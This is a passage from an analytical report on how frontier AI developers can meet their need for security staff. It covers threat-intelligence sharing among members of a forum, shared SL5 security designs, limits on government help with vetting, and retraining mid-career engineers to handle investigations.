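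If one member works out how a hacking group got into its systems, the other five can look for the same signs without repeating the investigation. That could save each company weeks of a threat intelligence specialist's time, but each still needs someone who can understand the warning and search its own network. Meserole wants members to focus on sharing information that companies can act on, because too many minor warnings would take up the time that sharing is supposed to save.

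Common standards save effort in a similar way. The SL5 Standard, for example, lets developers use the same experts' designs for isolated networks and personnel checks. The SL5 Task Force also plans to build prototypes of new security measures. A company that adopts a tested design needs fewer people capable of creating one, although its engineers still have to adapt the design to the company's data centres. A hidden flaw in the design would probably affect every company that uses it.

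Meserole argues that established security methods, such as access controls, monitoring and attack exercises, still matter most for frontier AI, and that the technology's novelty doesn't require new ones. If he is right, many good engineers from banks and cloud companies could do a large part of the work without having worked in AI. He makes an exception for AI agents, whose security he calls an open research problem.

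Competition limits how much developers will share. A full account of a break-in can reveal how a company trains its models, and an account that leaves out the embarrassing parts may be useless to others. Meserole says members also need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to exchange. Developers can pool information about attackers, but US antitrust law prohibits them from agreeing not to hire each other's investigators. xAI isn't a member of the forum, so it can't count on getting the same warnings.

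### What the government can take over

The government knows things about foreign intelligence services that no company could learn by hiring more people. It can intercept communications, run spies and compare cases across many industries. It could also help with vetting, as the White House mentioned in June 2026, so developers would need fewer investigators of their own.

*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. A company that reports a suspicious employee may hear little back, because investigators want to protect their sources or a possible prosecution. The company then needs an experienced investigator of its own to decide whether to suspend the employee and to work out whether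 anyone else was involved.

Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Meserole says the government should make clear when the public could get access to sensitive information that a developer has volunteered. A developer that fears its weaknesses will be publicized will report less, leaving agencies with less to warn others about. Even a willing agency may struggle to help with the technical side, since the government has few specialists in frontier AI.

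Government help therefore replaces some research on attackers and perhaps some vetting, but AI developers still need people to search their networks after a warning arrives and cleared staff to receive classified warnings.

### Training people the developer already has

Beginners who start now will not be senior in time for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, but mid-career people could be. A security engineer with five years' experience in 2026 will have eight in 2029. An infrastructure engineer who has spent ten years running large computer systems may be an even better candidate, because she already knows how her company trains its models and where it stores the weights. She would have to learn how attackers behave, ideally by working on real investigations with someone who has faced them.

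Short courses and fellowships can only start this process. The university centre that Banstola and colleagues studied also trains students, who work there for 10 to 20 hours a week for one or two years, equivalent to between three months and a year of full-time work. Casoria and colleagues count an analyst as senior only after six years. A six-month fellowship might teach an experienced network engineer enough to join a detection team, but she would still need supervision in her first serious incident.

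The university centre shows how a few experienced people can train many others. It has 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, with two full-time analysts and two managers. Only experienced analysts were invited to use the AI assistant, so beginners continued to learn the work by hand. An AI developer that automated all its simple cases would save money now, but its trainees would have fewer chances to learn what an ordinary alert looks like.

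Trained people may also leave. Casoria and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years. AI developers might retain more of them, because they pay well and staff who leave early lose unvested shares. But competitors also want to hire engineers who have learned to defend a frontier AI developer against states.

Teaching also takes up the time of the developer's scarcest staff. If ten experts each spent one day a week training others, their team would lose the equivalent of two full-time experts until the trainees could work alone. A developer with ten experts could probably accept that, but one with only two might have to pay for outside help while it trained more.
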